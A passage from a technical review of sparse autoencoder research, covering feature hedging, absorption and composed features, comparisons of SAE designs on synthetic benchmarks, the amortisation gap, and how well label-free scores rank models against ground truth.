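Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about this effect, both for tied SAEs without offsets. Theorem F.1 covers two perpendicular features and an SAE with two units, only one of which may be active at a time. If the features ever occur together, the SAE with the lowest error has units that mix them. In their example, f₁ occurs alone in 40% of samples and with f₂ in another 40%, and f₂ almost never occurs alone. The true dictionary has an average loss of 0.4. Replacing the first unit with a 60:40 mixture of the two features lowers the loss to 0.154.

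This repeats the one-unit calculation with p = q = 0.4, because the second unit is hardly ever active. But the example fixes the second unit at f₂, which rules out a better solution. If the units were f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, each kind of sample would have its own unit and the loss would be zero.

Theorem F.2 covers any number of features and a TopK SAE. Take the true dictionary and tilt the unit for feature i slightly towards feature j:

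new direction = (fᵢ + εfⱼ)/√(1 + ε²)

Call A the event that unit i is active and feature j is present, but unit j misses the top K. In such a sample, the true dictionary leaves feature j out of the reconstruction, and the tilted unit restores a little of it. With strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, the error is

(mⱼ − εmᵢ)² / (1 + ε²)

which falls at a rate of 2mᵢmⱼ as ε starts to increase. In all other samples, the tilt adds an error proportional to ε². For a small enough tilt, ε² is negligible next to ε, so the total loss must fall:

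slope of the loss at ε = 0 is −2 × P(A) × E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

The true dictionary is therefore not even a local optimum if any sample has more than K active features. In the one-unit example, P(A) is q and both strengths are 1, which gives the slope of −2q found earlier.

The theorem does not quite match the experiments. It predicts a positive tilt whenever two features occur together in a sample of type A, whether or not they are correlated. In the experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the negative sign to E[mᵢmⱼ | A] changing sign with the correlation, but this expectation cannot be negative because both strengths are positive. The likelier explanation is that the trained SAEs had offsets. An offset can supply the average of the missing features, as in the one-unit experiments, so a tilt then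 helps only if the features are correlated.

#### Why a standard plot rejects the correct model

SAE papers commonly judge designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made this plot for the 50-feature data and included the ground-truth SAE, whose directions they held fixed while varying its L0. Below the true L0, the trained SAEs had lower error than the ground-truth SAE, even at an L0 of 1, where their units barely resembled the features. A researcher relying on this plot would therefore have rejected a training method that always found the true features.

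At an L0 of 11 or more, the ground-truth SAE can include every active feature, and since the features are perpendicular, it reconstructs them almost perfectly. No other SAE can have a noticeably lower error, so the mixtures at an L0 of 18 need a different explanation. Wrong dictionaries probably score about as well as the true one there, because with seven spare units per sample, many of them can also reconstruct the data.

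#### Changing L0 during training

Correcting L0 later in training does not necessarily fix what an SAE learned at the wrong L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the 50-feature data, moving L0 steadily to 11 over the first 25,000 steps and holding it there for the last 5,000. The SAE that started at an L0 of 20 ended with the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong units.

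At the final L0, the objective no longer favoured those wrong units, so it was training that failed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the SAE was stuck in a local optimum. It may also have needed more than 5,000 steps to recover, although the other SAE recovered in that many.

### Absorption

The reconstruction error favours the wrong answer in hedging, whereas the sparsity term favours it in feature absorption. The sparsity term can do this even when every feature has a unit and the reconstruction is perfect.

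In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with four units on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was active in 25% of samples and the others in 5%. When the features fired independently, the SAEs recovered them exactly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features (the child) fire only when the common one (the parent) did, still in 5% of samples. The child's unit now pointed along the sum of parent and child, and the parent's unit switched off whenever the child was active. The other two features were unaffected.

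Their proof uses a number δ between 0, for no absorption, and 1, for full absorption:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's unit | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child's unit | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

If only the parent is active, its unit has strength 1 and the child's has 0. If both are active, the strengths are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

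The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the average total strength is

p + q(2 − δ)

This total falls steadily as δ rises, so any weight on the sparsity penalty makes full absorption the best solution of this form. For the trained example, with p = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the total falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof overstates how much absorption lowers the total, because its decoder direction for the child's unit has length √(1 + δ²), whereas SAE training normally keeps all directions at length 1. With that restriction, the child's unit needs a strength of √(1 + δ²), and full absorption lowers the total only to 0.27. The total still falls continuously as δ rises from 0 to 1, so the conclusion holds.

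Real features will not have such regular strengths, and Chanin and colleagues tested two departures from the simple case. In the first, the parent's strength varied, and its unit no longer always switched off when the child was active. When both features had strength 1, the parent's unit fired at 0.22, apparently correcting the amount of the parent that the child's unit supplied. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its unit did not fire. In the second test, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent's unit then fired at 0.67 when both features were active, compared with 1 when the parent was alone. BatchTopK SAEs also showed absorption. They have no penalty on strength, but representing two features with one unit leaves room in the code for something else.

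The same researchers found absorption in SAEs for language models, using words whose first letter is known. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B has a unit that seems to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A unit for the word "short" fires instead. This unit's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a probe for initial S, about a fifth of the main unit's similarity. However, it fires about five times as strongly as the main unit, so it supplies a similar amount of the S direction.

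To check that the model used this component, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter and measured the effect of switching off the "short" unit. The effect was large, but it disappeared almost entirely once they removed the S direction from the unit. They found some absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more in wider and sparser ones.

### Composed features

Sparsity can also favour a wrong answer when there is no hierarchy. Suppose every picture contains one colour and one shape, such as a red circle. An SAE might learn a unit for each combination instead of separate units for colours and shapes.

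*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports a test with two sets of two features, which can stand for red or green and circle or square. Each sample contained one feature from each set, chosen independently. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, and SAEs then learned to reconstruct the compressed data. The network stored the features of each set in opposite directions, for example with red and green pointing right and left, and circle and square pointing up and down. The SAEs mostly learned the four diagonals, which represent combinations such as red circle.

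The oracle comparison explains why. Suppose a sample's colour has strength a and its shape has strength b. The true dictionary and the diagonals both reconstruct the sample perfectly. The true dictionary does so with a total strength of a + b. The diagonals use (a + b)/√2 on one unit and |a − b|/√2 on a neighbouring one, which adds up to √2 times the larger of a and b. If a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the total averages 1 for the true dictionary and 0.94 for the diagonals. If a and b are always equal, the averages are 1 and 0.71.

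Equal strengths weaken the test, because the data then lie on just four rays and the combinations are arguably the natural description. With independent strengths, that argument no longer applies, yet the SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently. Some runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found the true features. Other runs with the same settings found the diagonals and had a lower loss, as the calculation predicts.

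In a further test, 75% of the samples contained only one feature. The SAEs found the true features more often, but still not reliably. The post attributes the remaining failures to the sparsity penalty as well, but training was probably the cause, because the true dictionary now scores better on the objective. A single feature of strength a gives a total activation of a with the true dictionary and √2 a with the diagonals. If the network stores the features as before, the average totals are 0.63 for the true dictionary and 0.77 for the diagonals. Starting some runs from the true directions would show whether training was the cause.

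The incentive to combine features grows with the number of units. Dorrell shows that whenever two units with different directions are active for the same sample, a new unit pointing at the sample could reconstruct it equally well with less total strength. With enough units, the best dictionary under the usual penalty therefore has one unit for each ray of data, which makes it nearly a lookup table. Limiting the number of units counteracts this. For example, ten colours and ten shapes form 100 combinations but only 20 features, so an SAE with 20 units cannot give each combination its own unit. The researchers behind the colour-and-shape test expect SAEs to recover the true features in such cases, but had not yet tested this.

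### Remedies and their costs

Changing only the number of units or only the sparsity penalty exchanges one error for another. More units reduce hedging but tend to increase absorption. A stronger sparsity penalty prevents hedging between positively correlated features but also rewards absorption and composed features.

Setting L0 correctly would prevent the mixing in *Sparse but Wrong*, but the right value is unknown for real data and depends on the width of the SAE. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 units on the 50-feature data, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is the L0 of the 25 most common features. Some hedging remained even at that L0.

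They also tried using the similarity between the learned directions to adjust L0 automatically during training. The search has to start with L0 too high and lower it slowly, since an L0 that is too low can do lasting damage. The method worked very well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each unit, were easier to set. On the toy data, a wide range of penalty weights gave an L0 close to the true one.

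Another idea, penalising learned directions for being similar, failed on the colour-and-shape data. The diagonals are at right angles or opposite to each other, just like the true directions, so the penalty is the same for both dictionaries. A version that used absolute similarity sometimes made things worse, because two units became identical and could not separate again. Such a pair adds 1 to the penalty. Turning one of the two units towards an empty part of the space would first bring it to 45 or 135 degrees from all three other units, where it would add 3 × 0.71, or 2.1.

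Cui and colleagues changed the weights in the reconstruction loss. On synthetic data where many features were active at once, their SAE reproduced the true features with less error than an ordinary SAE.

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption by arranging the units in nested groups and requiring each group to reconstruct the data without the units outside it. If a parent's unit is in the smallest group, switching it off whenever a child is active would leave that group with a large error. But a small group is in effect a narrow SAE, which leads to hedging.

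In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two errors cancel. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder, and absorption subtracts some. They trained SAEs with four units on one parent and three children, using the loss

total loss = β × (loss of the first unit alone) + (loss of all four units)

The parent was active in 25% of samples, and each child in 15% of those. Training started from the correct solution. With β = 0, which is an ordinary SAE, the model moved away and absorbed the parent. When only the first unit's own loss could affect that unit, equivalent to an infinite β, it hedged. With β = 0.25, it stayed almost exactly at the correct solution, so that solution is nearly stable, but this does not show that training would find it from a random start.

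The right β also depends on how often each child occurs. When the three children were active in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's samples, the best compromise was β = 0.17. At that value, the parent's unit still contained a little of the most common child and was slightly suppressed by the rarest. A separate weight for each pair of units might remove these errors, but on real data there would be no known true features to tune the weights against.

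## Reconstruction and recovery compared across sparse autoencoder designs

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture published the first encouraging result in 2022. They trained a plain SAE, with a ReLU encoder and a penalty on the sum of the strengths, on sparse sums of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. With a suitable penalty, the SAE found nearly all of the true directions, though they had thought it might well reconstruct the data without finding them.

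The penalty weight could range from about 0.03 to 0.3. The SAE could have up to eight times as many units as features, although larger dictionaries needed a stronger penalty. When the penalty was too weak, reconstruction error was low but recovery was poor.

Readers of the post objected that two features per dimension was a very favourable ratio. In these data, a feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour is only about 0.2. The team agreed that features in real networks probably interfere more, and that this might explain why its results on a small language model looked so different.

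The features were also less correlated than the team had intended. The generator drew correlated firing rates once, then switched each feature on independently at its own rate. One feature's activity therefore gave no information about any other's, so the data could not reveal hedging or absorption.

### Thirty-two features per dimension

Korznikov and colleagues made the test harder by putting 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per sample. They made it easier in one respect by giving every SAE the correct number of units and the correct L0. They compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs.

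When all features had the same firing rate, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK unit. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

An explained variance of 0.67 sounds respectable, but a random dictionary would do nearly as well. Take a data vector x of length 1 and m random directions in D dimensions. The dot products of x with these directions roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√D. Keep the k largest, call them c₁ to c_k, and let s be the sum of their squares. Now use them as the code, multiplied by a constant α:

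x̂ = α(c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_k d_k)

The dot product of x̂ with x is αs. The squared length of x̂ is about α²(s² + s), because the parts of the directions perpendicular to x are random and largely independent of each other. The best α is 1/(1 + s), which gives

explained variance ≈ s / (1 + s)

Here k is 20 and m is 3,200, so the selected dot products come from the top 0.625% of the bell curve. The average squared value in that part of a standard bell curve is 8.0, so s is 20 × 8.0 / 100 = 1.6 and the explained variance is about 0.62. An SAE could reach this value without changing its random initial dictionary.

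The true dictionary would not do much better with a one-step encoder. If both the encoder and the decoder use the true directions, an active feature contributes about 1 to its own unit's input, but the other active features add interference with a standard deviation of almost 0.5. Many of the 3,180 inactive features would then have larger inputs than active ones by chance, and only about 7 of the 20 selected units would be correct. By a similar estimate, the explained variance would be around 0.7.

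Replacing a random dictionary with the true one improves explained variance by less than 0.1, which gives training only a weak signal. This also suggests that the three designs failed because of training rather than because a wrong dictionary scored better on the objective. A BatchTopK SAE could have used the weights TopK learned, and would probably have reconstructed the data slightly better with them than with its own.

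Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on active units, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is plausible, but the number of active features in the data varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so BatchTopK's flexible limit should have suited the data better.

### Was the test fair?

Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. It shows that the number of dimensions needed to recover a code grows in proportion to k ln(N/k), where N is the number of features and k is the number active. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million features with 100 active, which would need about 920 dimensions. A common, more cautious rule for efficient methods is 2k ln(N/k).

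The first formula requires 101 dimensions for the data of Korznikov and colleagues, and the second requires 203. The data have only 100, so even a good search algorithm given the true dictionary might return wrong codes. SynthSAEBench-16k has 768 dimensions, more than the roughly 420 that the cautious rule requires.

However, these rules apply to finding the code when the dictionary is known. Learning the dictionary is a different problem, because a direction can emerge from many samples even if the code for each one is unreliable. TopK's 99.9% result shows that the dictionary could be learned from these data, so it was fair to expect the other designs to recover the directions, but not to produce accurate codes.

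### Rare features

When firing rates were unequal, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Matryoshka recovered a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

These percentages weight every feature equally, however rarely it is active. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, the top 8% would account for about 54% of all feature activity, and TopK's 43% would account for about 99%. TopK would then have missed only features active in fewer than about one sample in 1,100.

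This would be good enough for describing a typical input, but it may not be for a researcher looking for something that rarely happens.

### SynthSAEBench: the best reconstruction and the best recovery

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on SynthSAEBench-16k: the plain SAE with a strength penalty, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. Each SAE had 4,096 units and trained on 200 million samples. L0 ranged from 15 to 45, with five random starts at each value. The plain and JumpReLU designs do not set L0 directly, so an automatic controller adjusted their penalty during training until L0 reached the target.

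Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but poor recovery, so a researcher choosing by reconstruction would have picked one of the worst designs for finding features. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were close to each other on every measure.

Matryoshka's lead fits what is known about hedging and absorption, both of which mix features within a unit. The nested groups penalize some of this mixing, so a Matryoshka SAE reconstructs its input somewhat less accurately, but its units stay closer to the true features.

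The benchmark may also suit the Matryoshka design unusually well. The design's nested groups contained 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 units, and the first three sizes equal the numbers of roots, children and grandchildren in the generator's trees. The roots are also the most common features, which training most encourages the smallest group to learn. This match cannot fully explain Matryoshka's lead, because the lead persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used deeper trees with two children per parent.

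The general pattern also held under different correlations and firing rates. In one exception, the plain SAE had the best MCC when firing strengths varied a great deal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why.

Matryoshka SAEs did worse at low L0, apparently because many of their units rarely fired. The usual remedy is an extra loss that trains inactive units to reconstruct what the active ones miss. In a Matryoshka SAE, however, the smallest group of units misses much more than the full set does. Computing the extra loss separately for each group reduced the number of inactive units and improved recovery, but did not fully solve the problem.

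The supervised probes described earlier reached an F1 of 0.974, and no SAE design came close. A logistic regression probe compares a weighted sum of the input with a threshold, just as a ReLU unit does to determine whether it is active. One-step encoders can therefore detect these features almost perfectly, so the SAEs' lower F1 must come mainly from the weights they learned.

### How Matching Pursuit benefits from overlap

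A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It builds the code one unit at a time:

1. Start with the whole data vector as the remainder.
2. Find the unit whose direction has the largest dot product with the remainder.
3. Add this dot product to the unit's entry in the code, and subtract that amount of the unit's direction from the remainder.
4. Repeat until there have been k steps.

A sequential encoder chooses each unit based on what the earlier units have already reconstructed, which a one-step encoder cannot do. This lowers the reconstruction error, but it can also reward learning the wrong directions.

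Two features from the earlier example have directions v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₃ = (0.96, 0.28) and strengths 5.5 and 4.5. Without the offset, the sample is (7.62, 5.66). Its dot products with the two directions are 9.1 and 8.9, so Matching Pursuit selects v₁ first and subtracts 9.1v₁, which is too much because part of the 9.1 came from the other feature. The remainder is (2.16, −1.62), which is perpendicular to v₁. The second step uses v₃ to remove part of this remainder, leaving a squared error of 4.7.

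Replacing v₃ with the wrong direction (0.8, −0.6) reduces the error to zero, because this direction lies exactly along the remainder and the second step removes all of it. The same two directions also reconstruct every other mixture of the two features perfectly. Matching Pursuit therefore achieves lower reconstruction error with a dictionary in which one direction has a similarity of only 0.6 to the true feature than with the true directions. An ordinary SAE could reconstruct these mixtures with the true directions, because its separate encoder weights can correct for the overlap.

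The overlap in this example is much larger than is typical in SynthSAEBench-16k, but the benchmark has thousands of units to choose from. To test the effect of overlap, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with L0 fixed at 25. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. Explained variance fell for the other designs.

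The formula for random dictionaries helps explain this. With 4,096 random directions and 25 active units, it gives an explained variance of 0.21 in 768 dimensions but 0.44 in 256. In a smaller space, some unit is likely to lie near any given remainder, whether or not it represents a feature in the sample. Every design benefits from this, but in a one-step encoder, interference between units also grows. Matching Pursuit avoids much of that interference by recomputing the remainder after it chooses each unit.

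Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that more powerful encoders can easily overfit, which might be why simple ones are hard to beat.

### The amortisation gap

Classical sparse coding searches for the best code separately for each input. An SAE instead learns one function that produces a code for any input in one step, which shares the computation across the whole dataset. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and the resulting loss of accuracy is the amortisation gap.

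In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that a one-step encoder always has an amortisation gap if there are more features than dimensions and any two features can be active together. For contradiction, suppose an encoder without offsets returns the exact code for every sparse sample. Let hᵢⱼ be the input to unit i's ReLU when only feature j is active, with strength 1.

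1. When feature i is active alone, unit i must return 1, so hᵢᵢ = 1.
2. When another feature j is active alone, unit i must return 0, so hᵢⱼ is zero or negative.
3. When both are active, the inputs add up, so unit i receives 1 + hᵢⱼ. It must still return 1, so hᵢⱼ = 0.
4. The table of all hᵢⱼ therefore has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which makes its N rows linearly independent. But the data pass through only D dimensions, so at most D rows can be independent, and D is smaller than N.

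The theorem requires the encoder to return exact strengths for every possible combination of features. O'Neill and colleagues point out that this is compatible with earlier proofs that simple encoders succeed with high probability on random samples. The theorem does not apply to encoders with several steps. It therefore shows that the gap exists but not how large it is.

The two synthetic datasets suggest that its size varies widely. In the 100-dimensional data, a one-step encoder with the true directions would mostly select the wrong units. On SynthSAEBench-16k, one-step probes detect the common features almost perfectly, although the probes don't have to measure the features' strengths.

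To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, and separated the learning of codes from the learning of directions:

- **With known codes,** they trained encoders directly to predict them. A network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder.
- **With a known dictionary,** the networks with a hidden layer again beat the SAE encoder, by almost 10%. A separate search for each sample, starting from the SAE's code, did best.
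- **With neither known,** sparse coding had an MCC over 10% higher than the other methods for the codes. For the dictionary, both sparse coding and the network with a hidden layer beat the SAE by about 10%.

They repeated the first comparison with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active, and the gap was slightly larger.

The generator may exaggerate sparse coding's lead. According to the paper, the strengths follow a standard normal distribution, so half of them are negative. Sparse coding as described can return negative values, but an encoder that ends in a ReLU cannot. The comparison between the SAE and the network with a hidden layer does not have this problem, because both encoders end in the same kind of function.

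### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude instead that the main obstacle is learning the dictionary, not computing the code. They used FISTA, an algorithm that improves each sample's code over many small steps. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly in every setting they tried, even when the test samples contained combinations of features that were absent from training. With a dictionary learned by an SAE, it did not recover them as well, because the learned directions were substantially wrong.

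An experiment by Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suggests how the two diagnoses fit together. They generated data from between 3,072 and 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. They trained SAEs, kept the learned dictionaries fixed, and used FISTA to find better codes. These are some of the results when all features had the same firing rate:

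| Design | Features | Similarity of learned to true directions | MCC of codes, SAE's encoder | MCC of codes, FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| Plain SAE | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

When the dictionary was good, the encoder was the main remaining problem and FISTA removed most of the error, but better codes made no difference if the dictionary was bad.

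The TopK runs with many features resemble the failures in 100 dimensions. The formula for random dictionaries predicts an explained variance of 0.38 for 9,216 units and 0.40 for 12,288. The measured values were 0.403 and 0.400, so these SAEs reconstructed the data about as well as untrained, random dictionaries would.

Choi and colleagues then used FISTA throughout training instead of only afterwards. Their method recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 combinations of dictionary size and firing rates, including those where the six SAE designs they tested did badly. A plausible reason is that every update to the dictionary depends on the current codes, so a poor encoder also leads to poor dictionary directions. If so, the encoder would be a partial cause of errors in the dictionary.

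However, the experiment does not isolate the encoder, because the method also recalculates the strengths without the sparsity penalty and discourages units that are active together from pointing in similar directions. These additions may be important, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues had good results at small scale when they learned dictionaries with FISTA, but failed with large numbers of features.

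Matching Pursuit also shows that a better search for codes does not guarantee a better dictionary. The features of Choi and colleagues were active independently, and there was a unit for each, so the true dictionary was probably close to the best solution. SynthSAEBench-16k has feature hierarchies and fewer units than features, so some wrong directions score better on the objective than the true ones, and a more accurate search might bring the dictionary closer to them. Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary never gives a parent and its child separate directions assumes this kind of search. The additional steps used by Choi and colleagues might change the outcome, but tests on independent features cannot show whether they would.

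### Why the studies disagree

The main results were as follows. Similarity is the cosine between learned and true directions, averaged over units or matched pairs.

| Study | Dimensions | True features | SAE units | L0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 256 | 512 | 512 | Set by the penalty | Plain SAE recovered nearly all features |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal rates | 100 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 20 | TopK recovered 99.9%, the others almost none |
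| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal rates | 100 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 20 | TopK recovered 43%, the others 7–9% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 4,096 | 15–45 | Matryoshka had the best recovery, Matching Pursuit the best reconstruction |
| Korznikov and colleagues on SynthSAEBench | 768 | 16,384 | 3,200 | 20 | Similarity 0.64 for TopK, 0.31 for Matryoshka |
| Choi and colleagues, fewest features | 768 | 3,072 | 3,072 | About 60 | Similarity 0.98 for both the plain SAE and TopK |
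| Choi and colleagues, three times as many | 768 | 9,216 | 9,216 | About 60 | Similarity 0.78 for the plain SAE, 0.23 for TopK |

The percentages are not estimates of a single recovery rate because, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns, such figures come from different generators, designs and matching rules. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a lower figure than those in the table, with at most 3.6% of the true features recovered in any run, but it counts a feature as recovered only if the similarity is above 0.95, where Korznikov and colleagues require 0.8. The paper describes the result as a gap between what is recoverable in principle and what SAEs recovered.

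Choi and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies reported success and others failure because their data differed. In their own tests, recovery fell as the number of features grew and as firing rates became more unequal. Such differences probably explain much of why early work at Conjecture succeeded and later attempts failed.

The data cannot be the whole explanation, because the ranking of designs also changes. TopK was by far the best design in 100 dimensions but did much worse than a plain SAE on the larger dictionaries of Choi and colleagues. Those data should have been easier, because they have 768 dimensions for 9,216 features, and the cautious compressed-sensing rule requires only about 600. The 100-dimensional data have half the dimensions the rule requires.

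The amount of training may be responsible. Choi and colleagues trained with five passes over a million samples, while training on SynthSAEBench-16k used 200 million samples. They chose this amount to make insufficient training unlikely, and their own method succeeded with it, so the samples contained enough information. But a design that learns more slowly might have needed more training.

The clearest disagreement concerns a single benchmark. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best of their five:

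| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Similarity, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Similarity, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The similarity here must be an average over units, not features. With 3,200 units for 16,384 features, most features would have no unit of their own, so the average over all features would be only about 0.32 even if every unit were perfect.

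Matryoshka's last place contradicts the other study, but TopK's first place does not, because that study did not include the ordinary TopK design. The choice of score probably does not explain the contradiction, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compared directions and Matryoshka had their best MCC. It more likely comes from how each group trained its SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their 100-dimensional experiment, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the JumpReLU settings to the benchmark and designed an additional loss for Matryoshka.

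Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's advantage as an artefact of their simple data, because it did not carry over to language model activations, where SAEs with parts frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. But TopK also led in their run on SynthSAEBench, which has correlations and hierarchies, so the simplicity of the data does not fully explain its advantage. TopK may be easier to train with standard settings.

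The table also qualifies the claim that reconstruction is uninformative. At an L0 of 20, a random dictionary would have an explained variance of about 0.17, so BatchTopK's 0.799 reflects real learning, even though its units had an average similarity of only 0.322 to the true features. The four designs also rank in the same order on reconstruction and recovery at that L0. In the tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, however, the design with the best reconstruction had poor recovery. Reconstruction may therefore help identify a badly trained SAE, but become misleading once the designs are well trained and differ mainly in which features they mix.

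## Whether scores that need no ground truth can pick the right model

With real data, researchers have to choose between trained models without knowing the true features. They rely on label-free scores, which don't require the true features (although some use other labels, such as the language of a text). Researchers can test these scores on synthetic data, where the true features are known. They train many models, compute each model's label-free score, measure how well it recovers the true features, and check whether the two results rank the models alike. They usually measure this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

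### Twelve thousand image models

Locatello and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in 2019. They trained six types of variational autoencoder on seven image datasets with known factors. Each type was trained on each dataset at six strengths of regularisation, with 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. Every model had the same network architecture and a code of ten entries.

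All six objectives encourage independent code entries, but in different ways. β-VAE changes the weight of the second term in the loss, and AnnealedVAE gradually lets the code carry more information during training. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, which measures how dependent the entries are on one another. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise the difference between the overall distribution of codes and one with independent entries.

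On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Objective and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. If the scores follow bell curves, a run with a setting one standard deviation better than average would still score lower than a run with an average setting about 20% of the time. So even a researcher who knows the best setting needs a way to tell a good run from a bad one.

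Locatello and colleagues tried to pick models using four scores that need no labels: the reconstruction error, the second term of the loss, the two combined, and the total correlation. Some of these correlated with some disentanglement scores on some datasets, but not consistently. Their impossibility theorem partly explains this result. An entangled model can fit the images exactly as well as a disentangled one, so a score based only on fit cannot distinguish them.

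A further problem with total correlation is that training penalises it in codes drawn at random from the encoder's distribution for each image, while researchers normally use the mean of that distribution as the representation. As regularisation became stronger, the total correlation of the random codes generally fell, while that of the means generally rose. The noise in the random codes probably hides the correlation between the means. Suppose the means of two entries have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each entry reduces the correlation to about 0.009. The penalty is then close to zero, even though the means are still strongly correlated.

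Another approach is to find good settings on a dataset with known factors and reuse them elsewhere. The chosen settings did at least as well as a random model in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and the score stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score changed too. Settings transferred well between dSprites and Color-dSprites, but these differ only in the colour of the shapes.

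### An audit of the scores for sparse autoencoders

Most label-free scores for SAEs come from SAEBench, and many of them use labelled text, which the four scores above did not. Chanin tested three of them against ground truth in his 2026 audit:

- *Sparse probing* selects the k units whose activity best separates texts with and without some concept, such as being in French, and trains a classifier on those units alone. High accuracy with few units suggests that the SAE represents the concept compactly.
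- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It switches off the N units that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more accuracy that classifier loses than the others.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors and female non-doctors. It switches off the N units most associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias returns on balanced data.

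The synthetic versions replace the concepts with features of SynthSAEBench-16k, so "is this text French?" becomes "is feature 1,347 active?" Because a human concept may not correspond to a single feature, some tasks use combinations, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". Other tasks use features outside the 4,096 most frequent, for which the SAEs probably have no units. Doing well on these tasks should not raise an SAE's score.

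Chanin trained 35 SAEs, with five designs at seven values of L0 each. He added three deliberately degraded SAEs and an oracle, which has perfect recovery. These are some of the rank correlations across the 35 trained SAEs, with tasks on the 4,096 most frequent features:

| Score | Units used or switched off | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
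| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | 10 (standard) | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 (standard) | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

#### Sparse probing

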